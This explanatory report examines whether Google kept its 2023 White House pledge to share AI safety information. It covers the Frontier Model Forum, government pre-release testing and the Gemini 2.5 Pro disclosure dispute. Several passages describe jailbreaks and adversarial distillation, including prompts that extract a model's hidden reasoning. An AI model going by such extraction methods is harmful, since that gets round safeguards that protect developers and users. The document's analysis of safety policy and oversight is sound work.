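# Did Google keep its 2023 White House pledge to share AI safety information?

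## What exactly did Google promise to share?

The Voluntary AI Commitments are eight promises on safety, security and public trust that leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) made to US President Joe Biden's administration. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them at the White House on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Congress had passed no general law on AI, and *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) described the commitments as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for legislation.

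The signers promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, study AI's risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

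### Two versions of one promise

The White House published two versions of the promise to share information, which is second on the list. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet for the press, covers it in two sentences. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a three-page text, gives it a full paragraph.

| | Fact sheet | Three-page text |
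| --- | --- | --- |
| The undertaking | "commit to sharing information" | "work toward information sharing" |
| With whom | The industry, governments, civil society and academia | Companies and governments; civil society and academia appear only as groups to "engage", "as appropriate" |
| About what | Managing AI risks, including best practices and attempts to circumvent safeguards | Trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, attempts to circumvent safeguards |
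| By what means | "technical collaboration" | A "forum or mechanism" that companies establish or join |

The three-page text lists what the companies agreed to do, and the fact sheet summarizes it, so the text should take precedence where the two differ. Someone who has read only the fact sheet will expect more of Google than it agreed to. But only the text includes dangerous capabilities, which are arguably the most important thing a developer could disclose.

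"Work toward" sets no endpoint, and the text includes no date, schedule or required amount of information. A company could therefore break this part of the pledge only by making no real effort.

The subjects are clearer, though the White House defined none of them. "Trust and safety" is the industry's name for keeping abuse such as fraud and harassment off a product. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would cause serious harm if misused, such as helping to design a weapon. An emergent capability is one that appears in a new model without its developers aiming for it. Attempts to circumvent safeguards include "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The text sets no threshold for sharing any of this information. If Google's testers found that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, that would plainly be a dangerous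 capability, but the text has no rule on whom Google should tell or how soon.

The duty to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" is different because an outsider can check whether Google belongs to one, and one membership is enough. But the purpose attached to this duty is narrower than the commitment's heading. Companies must have a forum through which they can develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The next sentence says the forum "can facilitate" technical working groups and the sharing of information on new capabilities and threats. Since "can" only describes what the forum is able to do, a forum would still fit that sentence if its members never told each other about any threats.

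The clause that companies "will engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia is also worded as a duty. A company that didn't communicate with governments at all would breach it, but "closely" and "as appropriate" otherwise leave most of the judgment to the company.

Read literally, the information-sharing commitment obliges Google to join a standards forum and talk to governments, and the rest is aspiration. That reading is probably too generous to the companies, because the heading is about information on risks and would be pointless if the forum never passed any along. At least one signer thought the promise demanded more. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, told reporters that the companies had agreed to have testers break their models and then to share those methods with rival developers, which he called "a pretty significant commitment" (Carrier Management, 2023).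 The text does not go that far. It calls for shared standards on such testing and public disclosure of each company's procedures.

Wang and colleagues found the commitment too vague to score as worded, so they turned it into four yes-or-no indicators: sharing with companies, sharing with government, having a forum, and the forum sharing information on risks. Only having a forum is a firm duty in the text. The other three indicators test whether sharing happens, where the text says only "work toward" or "can". They are a fair reading of the promise's purpose but stricter than its wording, so Google could keep the promise as written and still fail them.

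The companies that joined in September 2023 agreed to slightly different wording. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) allows the forum to facilitate sharing only "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A confidentiality agreement is a contract, so a September signer could cite one as a reason not to share information. The July text that Google agreed to doesn't include this condition, only a general statement that the commitments are consistent with existing law.

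### Testing and public reporting are separate promises

Two other commitments touch on the same material, and it is easy to count a failure under one of them against another.

The first commitment concerns red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. Companies promised to test all major public releases of new models within scope, using independent experts as well as their own staff. Testers are to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking ability, the control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias. If Google released a major model that no outsider had tested, it would have broken this commitment, whatever it had told other companies. The text names no government body as a tester, but a government institute that tests a model before release serves both the testing and information-sharing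 promises, because it is an outside tester and learns things the company would otherwise keep to itself.

In the sixth commitment, companies promised to publish a report for every significant new model within scope, covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Developers usually put this in a model card, a public document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Publishing can also count towards sharing information, because officials and rival developers can read the report. A late or thin model card falls short of this commitment, but it does not show that Google failed to share information, since Google may have given the same facts to officials or rivals in private.

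Both promises cover dangerous capabilities. Companies need to publish their evaluations of these only as far as is "responsible". A public report should not include instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon, but other developers whose models have the same weakness would want to know about it. The overlap therefore makes sense, because companies and governments can privately share what is too sensitive to publish.

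This also makes the information-sharing commitment hard to verify. Wang and colleagues note that public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments under which companies agreed to make information public, so a company may keep the others without leaving public evidence. They add that a company may not have the authority to disclose what it has shared with governments or other companies. An outsider who finds no evidence of sharing therefore can't tell whether a company shared information confidentially or didn't share any.

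### Scope and duration

The commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Amazon's Titan, and PaLM 2, Google's leading language model at the time. These commitments therefore did not cover PaLM 2 or any less powerful model that Google might release later.

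For the September signers, the White House changed the standard of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. That wording covers more models when a company is behind the leaders, because its new model can outperform its previous best without outperforming everyone else's.

How far the limit affects information sharing is debatable. The paragraphs on testing and public reporting refer to models "within scope", but the paragraph on information sharing mentions only "frontier AI safety" and "frontier capabilities", not particular models. On a plain reading, Google's commitments on the forum and on engaging with governments would apply even if its latest model were outside that scope.

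The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The commitments have no fixed end date, and no clause ends them when a president leaves office. They also don't specify whose regulations would count. American regulations are the more natural reading, because the White House set out the commitments alongside its plans for bipartisan legislation in the United States. But a company might argue that the European Union's AI Act, which imposes binding duties on developers, covers some of the same issues.

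### Legal standing

The commitments have never been legally binding, as the law firm Jones Day told clients at the outset in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). O'Brien and Miller reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments lacked details on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House created no penalty for companies that fell short and, as Wang and colleagues found, no mechanism for monitoring companies' conduct or informing the public about it. The closest thing to oversight was the Biden administration's statement that it would continue to remind the companies of their responsibilities. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

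In October 2023, after the pledge, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which legally required companies building the most powerful AI models to share details about them with the government before release, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through an order that cancelled many of Biden's measures (Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*, 2025).

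The revocation of Biden's AI order ended a legal duty to give the government information, but it did not end the voluntary commitments, which companies had made three months before the order and which did not depend on it. Trump's AI order directed officials to identify actions taken under the Biden order that might conflict with the new policy, according to the law firm Davis Polk, but the commitments were not actions taken under that order. If anything, the revocation removed the federal requirement most likely to have replaced part of the information-sharing commitment.

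*2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*, a commentary by another law firm, Quarles, described the commitments' practical effect after the revocation as unclear. Shortly before Trump took office, the news site FedScoop asked all sixteen signers whether they would stick to the commitments. In its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Inflection and Scale AI said they would, Nvidia said its position had not changed, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article has no answer from Google.

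No federal law has since replaced the commitments. On 29 September 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, joined Trump and the heads of other AI companies in signing a new voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) described its steps as internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. None of these steps involves sharing information between companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that it had no enforcement mechanism and described it as a stopgap while Congress remained at an impasse. The condition for the 2023 commitments to expire has therefore not been met, at least at the federal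 level, so Google's promise still stands on its own terms.

### Google's account of delivery

In its statement on joining, *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, Google pledged to continue "sharing information and best practices" with the other signers and said it would publish regular progress reports on its work. Google DeepMind (2023), the company's AI laboratory, cited the commitments as part of a "meaningful baseline for collective action across the industry" in its response for the UK's AI Safety Summit that year.

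Later in 2023 Google published a progress report on all eight commitments. Under the information-sharing commitment, Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* has three entries:

- With other leading AI companies, Google established the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to develop standards and benchmarks for emerging safety and security issues in frontier models.
- Google joined the Synthetic Media Framework of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, to help develop good practice for creating and sharing media made with generative AI.
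- Google took part in "a number of information sharing sessions about Generative AI". The one it named was the summit of the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association of US state lawmakers, where it hosted a safety kiosk for its chatbot Bard, gave a presentation on generative AI safety and sat for a fireside chat.

Google listed some related work under other commitments. The work listed under testing includes its part in a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where more than 2,000 people tested language models from several companies. A published report on how Google built its own AI red team, with lessons for other organisations, is grouped with the entries for public reporting, research on societal risks and AI for society's challenges.

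## What has Google shared with other companies and with researchers?

The Frontier Model Forum is the main channel through which Google can pass risk information to its rivals, and Google lists it first in its account of how it fulfilled the pledge. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. By helping to found it, Google met the one duty in the information-sharing commitment that an outsider can easily check. It is much harder to find out what Google has told the other members. The members had no agreement on sharing information until March 2025, and the Forum has not said in its public accounts of that agreement what any one company contributed.

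### How the Forum works

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that identifies good safety practice, supports research and helps companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe dangers, above all advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company can join if it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives. Owen Larter, head of frontier policy at Google DeepMind, holds Google's seat. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) put revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is very little for a body whose members include several of the world's richest companies.

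The Frontier Model Forum has four working groups, on biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and "frontier AI frameworks", which are developers' written policies for managing the most severe risks. Much of the Forum's visible output is guidance. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. One brief, from March 2025, addresses the pledge's central problem: who should see the results when a company tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It proposes three tiers, with some results for the public, some for trusted experts only and some that stay private. The brief offers useful advice on sharing test results but does not provide Google's own.

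Google DeepMind also contributed to a scale for rating jailbreaks that the Frontier Model Forum released in November 2026, according to Larter in the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rank software flaws. A common scale should help a company decide which of its rivals' warnings to act on first. This one covers only cyber jailbreaks so far, and the Forum is taking public comments on it until 21 December 2026.

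This work on shared standards counts for something under the pledge, but it doesn't show that Google has told anyone about a particular danger.

### The agreement between members

On 28 March 2025, twenty months after the pledge, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* attributed part of the wait to legal work over the previous year, when staff worked with the members' experts and lawyers to settle what the companies could share and how to protect them when they did. The agreement's three categories only partly match the subjects of the July 2023 pledge.

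| Category in the agreement | The Forum's examples | Nearest subject in the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data | Attempts to circumvent safeguards |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate models, and their methods | Partly attempts to circumvent safeguards, partly model security, which is a separate commitment |
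| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons, offensive hacking, model autonomy | Dangerous or emergent capabilities |

The Forum limited the agreement to dangers to national security and public safety, which largely leaves out ordinary "trust and safety" risks. A new way of using chatbots for fraud or harassment would probably fall outside the agreement, although the pledge covers such abuse.

Only member companies may see what the others share, so governments, academics and civil society, all of whom the White House named in its fact sheet, receive no information directly under the agreement. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier AI companies next and to set up channels with governments "as needed".

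The agreement is also voluntary. It permits members to share information and gives them legal cover, but the Forum has not described any duty for a company that discovers a dangerous capability to tell the other members. Google's signature is evidence that it was willing to share information, or at least to receive it.

Recipients may use shared information only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, all connected with safety or security. A company may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test its own model, strengthen its safeguards or create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make a more competitive product.

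Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum arranged briefings for members on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about misuse, but it named no equivalent from Google. In February 2026 the Forum stated in its *Progress Update* that members had "successfully shared the covered information", including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Three months later the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

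Those statements are good reason to think that some exchange has taken place. But they don't include the number of reports, the name of any sender or an example of one company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. The Forum came closest to confirming Google's participation in the May brief, which lists Google DeepMind among the companies with which the Forum piloted sharing. Google may have sent dozens of warnings or mostly read warnings from other companies.

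### Two known exchanges

The best-known case became public on 6 April 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models.

The technique is called distillation. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers, which is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely do this with their own models. It becomes "adversarial" when an outsider does it covertly or against the owner's terms of service. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several methods, the most urgent of which target a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. Developers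 usually hide the full reasoning from users, so copiers write prompts that draw it out, or they ask the model to criticise and improve sample reasoning and then train their own model on its corrections.

This sharing has an obvious commercial motive as well as a stated safety one. Bloomberg Law described the aim as stopping Chinese competitors from gaining an edge, and the American companies would want that even if every copy had perfect safeguards. The Forum defends the sharing on safety grounds, arguing that copying can transfer a model's abilities without its protections. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, made the same case to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. He argued that if someone openly releases a copied model, attackers can use its hacking abilities without any safeguards to stop them (Meserole, 2026).

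That argument is sound but limited, and prompts that extract deliberately hidden reasoning are arguably attempts to circumvent safeguards. So the case falls partly within the pledge. A warning about an extraction method fits the pledge's wording, but a tip about which competitor is behind the queries is mainly business intelligence. The case is also weak evidence of how Google behaves when sharing is against its own interests. Google loses little by telling OpenAI that somebody is copying both companies' models, whereas telling it about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model would reveal what Google was about to launch.

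An earlier exchange took place outside the Forum. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, would eventually print passages from its training data, some containing personal details. They told OpenAI at the end of August, nearly six weeks after the pledge, and waited 90 days before publishing. This is the sort of disclosure the pledge describes, and the sender, the recipient and the flaw are all on record. However, the researchers were following a long-standing custom in computer security and might well have done the same without the pledge.

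### Why rivals hold back

Companies mention competition law more than any other obstacle. American antitrust law generally bars rivals from working together except in certain circumstances, such as designing industry standards. Sharing technical details of a jailbreak seems unlikely to harm customers, but safety cooperation can resemble conduct that would. For instance, if several companies agreed to delay a dangerous type of model, a regulator might see that as an agreement to restrict supply. Lawfare described a fear among AI companies that cooperation would bring scrutiny from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for regulators to clarify what safety coordination the law allows.

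Companies have had little official guidance on what they can share with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission last issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them under the Biden administration, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, and the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) moved the deadline to 21 May. Two weeks after the deadline, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what companies could share under antitrust and export control law, particularly about distillation.

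Trade secrets and security are further reasons for caution. An explanation of why a jailbreak works can reveal how a company built its safeguards. A working jailbreak is dangerous in itself, and every extra person who has it could leak it. The Forum adds that companies will share less if they fear a regulator will penalise them for what they admit, or if joining a sharing scheme triggers a legal duty to file incident reports.

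A closed forum is meant to address these worries together. Lawyers agree in advance on narrow categories of information to share, which exclude prices and product plans. Rules on use protect trade secrets, and a small membership with secure channels limits leaks. This design seems sensible, and it makes antitrust law a weaker excuse than in 2023, at least for withholding technical warnings, since six large companies and their lawyers have now accepted a way to share them.

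However, outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own account. In an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one commenter said the Forum might be "terrific" but wanted to know more before supporting it, because its members have an obvious incentive for safetywashing, or making themselves look safer than they are. The person who had recommended the Forum conceded that they had mostly used the Forum's own writing in their research.

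The objection has force because the companies whose conduct is in question also fund and oversee the Frontier Model Forum. The founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" in *Our purpose*, the Forum's launch statement of July 2023. The Forum's current summary of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of members' representatives. Keeping the content of a jailbreak secret is reasonable. But the Forum could, without helping attackers, publish how many reports each member sent and how many led to a fix, or it could let an independent auditor check the records.

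Tests of the models give only indirect evidence of whether companies share safety information. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the same attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest of four frontier models and none against the two strongest. So good defences have not spread evenly through the industry, though that may be because some companies know about them but have not adopted them.

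Google may soon belong to a second industry body. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch a standards organisation by early 2027, without government oversight. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) writes that it would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. Its incident-reporting rules could produce the kind of record the Forum lacks, but its enforcement powers were still undecided, and the companies would again be supervising themselves.

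### Researchers, non-profits and the public

Google has supported outside researchers mostly with money and resources. The largest joint project is the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that the Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second, in November 2025. The Forum took over management of the fund after the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that had run it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The annual report names Google as a donor but doesn't break down the total by company.

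The grants have produced tools that other people can use to find risks. One helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts that test whether models would help with bacterial weapons. Google has therefore helped researchers find dangerous capabilities themselves, which is valuable but different from sharing the results of its own tests.

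The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, is less closely related to the pledge's subject. It gives academics computing power, data and models from public and private contributors, including Google. Researchers may use these for safety work, but Google's contribution does not include warnings about risk. In its own progress report, Google cited its part in the Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media, which falls under good practice.

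MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none resisted jailbreaks as well as its ordinary safety score would suggest. A common benchmark lets outsiders compare companies on equal terms. But MLCommons makes the measurements itself, so the results are weak evidence of what a developer has been willing to disclose.

Researchers who find a flaw also need a way to report it to the company that can fix it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

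The clearest evidence that Google shares risk information is the reports its Threat Intelligence Group publishes on how criminals and state-backed hackers use AI, including Google's own Gemini models. Meserole relied on the November 2025 report, along with one from Anthropic, when he told Congress that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI throughout their operations, from scouting targets to stealing data. He also cited Google's report when he described the first known malware that uses an AI model to write malicious code during an attack. In February 2026 the group published a report on distillation, about two months before the press revealed that the companies were sharing information on it.

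These reports count as sharing in the pledge's sense because they cover actual misuse, Google publishes them under its own name, and anyone can read them. Their main limit is that they describe what outsiders have done with AI, and Google decides which cases to include. They would not normally include a dangerous ability that Google's own testers had found in a model before its release, which is the kind of information for which a private channel matters most.

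## What has Google shared with the US and UK governments?

Google has let the UK government's AI institute test its models since November 2023. It made a comparable agreement with the US government only in May 2026, almost three years after the White House pledge. Very little is public about which models officials in either country tested before release, or what Google told them about dangers its own staff had found.

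Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both test advanced models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, and rely on companies for access to models before release.

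A company can give an institute access to a model so that officials can run their own tests, or it can tell them what its own testers found. Sharing internal findings fits the wording of the pledge more closely, because the pledge is about information on risks. Access serves the same purpose less directly, since officials may miss a danger that the company already knows about, especially if they have only a few days to test. Access is also more useful before release, when the company can still fix a flaw that officials find or delay the launch. After release, anyone may already be exploiting the flaw.

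### The United States

Google's first formal tie to the US institute was its membership of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the standards agency NIST convened in February 2024. More than 200 companies, universities and non-profits joined to help develop guidance on testing AI and managing its risks. Membership did not require Google to show the institute a model or report a danger, so joining is not evidence that Google shared safety information.

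In August 2024, about a year after the pledge, two of Google's closest rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, each signed an agreement that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Google did not sign one. The pledge never required such an agreement, and Google may have briefed American officials in other ways. When reporters asked in April 2025 whether the institute had evaluated Google's newest model, Google did not answer, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

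Google DeepMind signed its own agreement on 5 May 2026, alongside Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out the main terms:

- CAISI can evaluate models before they are publicly available, assess them again after release and carry out related research.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which let testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.
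- Experts from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.
- The agreements "support information-sharing" and voluntary improvements to products.

This is the clearest evidence that Google has set up a way to share risk information with the government that asked for the pledge. But NIST did not say whether Google must submit every major model, how long before launch CAISI gets each one, or whether Google will hand over its own test results.

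NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It did not name a Gemini model among them. The total covers work up to the day of the announcement, so it doesn't show what the new agreement produced. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) identified the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose 2024 agreements continue on updated terms. The statement that the new agreements "build on previously announced partnerships" therefore doesn't mean that Google already had one.

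The pledge probably had little to do with the timing of the agreement. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering more oversight of AI, possibly including clearance of new models before release. A company facing that prospect has a good reason to volunteer for testing. Still, the agreement achieves part of what the pledge was meant to. Wang and colleagues gave Google a zero on sharing with government in 2025, before the agreement existed.

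In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether a company was following it.

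### The United Kingdom

At Bletchley, Google DeepMind and other leading developers backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. Google says it has partnered with the UK AI Security Institute "since its inception in November 2023" to test Google's most capable models (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*).

It is less clear how much of that testing took place before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that the institute was still unable to test most of the leading models before their launch. The institute gave a more positive account that year, describing "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing and promising to share more later, but it did not name the companies. Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had provided earlier generations of Gemini, its main family of models, for evaluation,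 but did not say whether the institute received them before launch. The UK record is therefore more favorable to Google than the US record for the same period, but it doesn't establish that early access was routine, and Google has said that it did not give early access to one important model.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published no model card. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had not published one because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into full production.

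Calling the model an experiment was a poor excuse. TIME reported that Google had rolled it out to all its free users within days, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". A model that hundreds of millions of people can use is a public release by any ordinary standard, and labeling it an experiment does not reduce any danger it poses.

On 9 April Fortune reported that the missing model card appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits (Nolan and Kahn). Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming". Google didn't say whether either government institute had evaluated the model.

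Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google told Fortune it would issue a more complete safety report "once per model family". On 28 April it added a 17-page document detailing specific tests. The document reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer technical report followed in late June. According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, none of these documents said whether a government had been involved.

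PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, then organised an open letter signed by 60 UK parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The letter, published on 29 August, called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with dates.

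Google told both Fortune and TIME that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", but it did not say when the checks had happened. It then told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after releasing the model on 25 March. It also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

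Most of the complaints are about promises other than the information-sharing commitment. Several are based on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other developers signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

| Complaint | Commitment it concerns | How well it stands up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google released the model without a safety report | The sixth White House commitment, on public reporting; a similar promise in the G7's 2023 code of conduct; the Seoul promises on transparency | Well: the first card was three weeks late and thin |
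| Google would not say whether governments had tested the model | Seoul commitment VIII, to explain how outsiders such as governments help assess risks | Well until August 2025, when Google told TIME about the UK institute |
| Google's first report came after release and did not mention outside testing | Seoul commitment I, to assess risks before deployment | Less well: Google says it ran its own tests first, and companies need consider outside results only "as appropriate" |

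PauseAI itself made a similar distinction, accusing Google of an explicit violation of commitment VIII but only of breaking the "spirit" of commitment I.

The UK institute's late access is the evidence that bears most directly on the information-sharing commitment. It doesn't prove a breach, because the White House text has no deadline and Google did eventually provide the model. But the institute was in effect testing what Google then considered its best model after release, so it could not have warned Google about a danger in time to affect the launch.

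Another Seoul promise is closer to the White House pledge than any in the table. Nolan and Kahn described it as a promise that companies would share details with their home governments when those details were too sensitive to publish. For Google, that means the US government. In its answer to TIME, Google mentioned the UK institute and private experts but not the US institute, so it is unclear whether American officials saw the model or Google's findings about it.

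### Gemini 3 and the UK partnership

Google seems to have done better with Gemini 3, released in November 2025. It said in its launch announcement that it had given early access to bodies including the UK institute. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked ministers whether four other developers had given the same pre-release access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. That policy protects companies' confidentiality, but it leaves the public dependent mostly on what the companies choose to say.

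Google disclosed less in its formal safety documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, complained that they did not name the outside testers, so readers couldn't verify whether a government institute was among them. Isaac and Larter later named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Gemini 3.

OpenAI has disclosed more than this. In answers collected by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025), it named both government institutes as testers of GPT-5 before release and listed the subjects each had examined. It also said the longest continuous access any outside tester had was two to three weeks, and that some access was to versions without safety filters. None of that would help an attacker, so security is a weak reason for Google to withhold the equivalent facts.

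In December 2025 Google DeepMind and the British government widened their cooperation. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the institute "priority technical access" to Google's frontier models and "enhanced technical information exchange" on what those models can do and on emerging security risks. The second promise matters more for the pledge because it covers information as well as model access. However, the memorandum doesn't say that priority access means access before release, or that the exchange includes the results of Google's internal tests. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and it lasts 36 months.

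Much of the new work is joint research on topics that include monitoring a model's written reasoning and AI's social, emotional and economic effects. Google says it will share "proprietary models, data and ideas" for this research, and UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes the sharing as two-way. Research on monitoring could help everyone catch dangerous behaviour, but publishing a joint paper is not the same as giving prompt warning about a particular model.

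Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to promising such a warning. It sets out how the company identifies "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose severe risk without extra protections. The February 2025 version stated an aim to share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reached such a level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The promise is useful, but Google judges whether the risk is unmitigated. If it decides that its safeguards have dealt with the danger, it need not tell any government that the model has reached that level.

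### Gemini 4 and the dispute over British testing

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). On 12 October, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported, citing the Telegraph, that the Trump administration had dropped the request.

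Google announced its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, before news of the reversal. If Google had received the same request, it would have been hard to blame the company for a delay in British testing. The episode shows that the UK institute can lose voluntary access because of a decision in Washington, even when a developer is willing to provide it.

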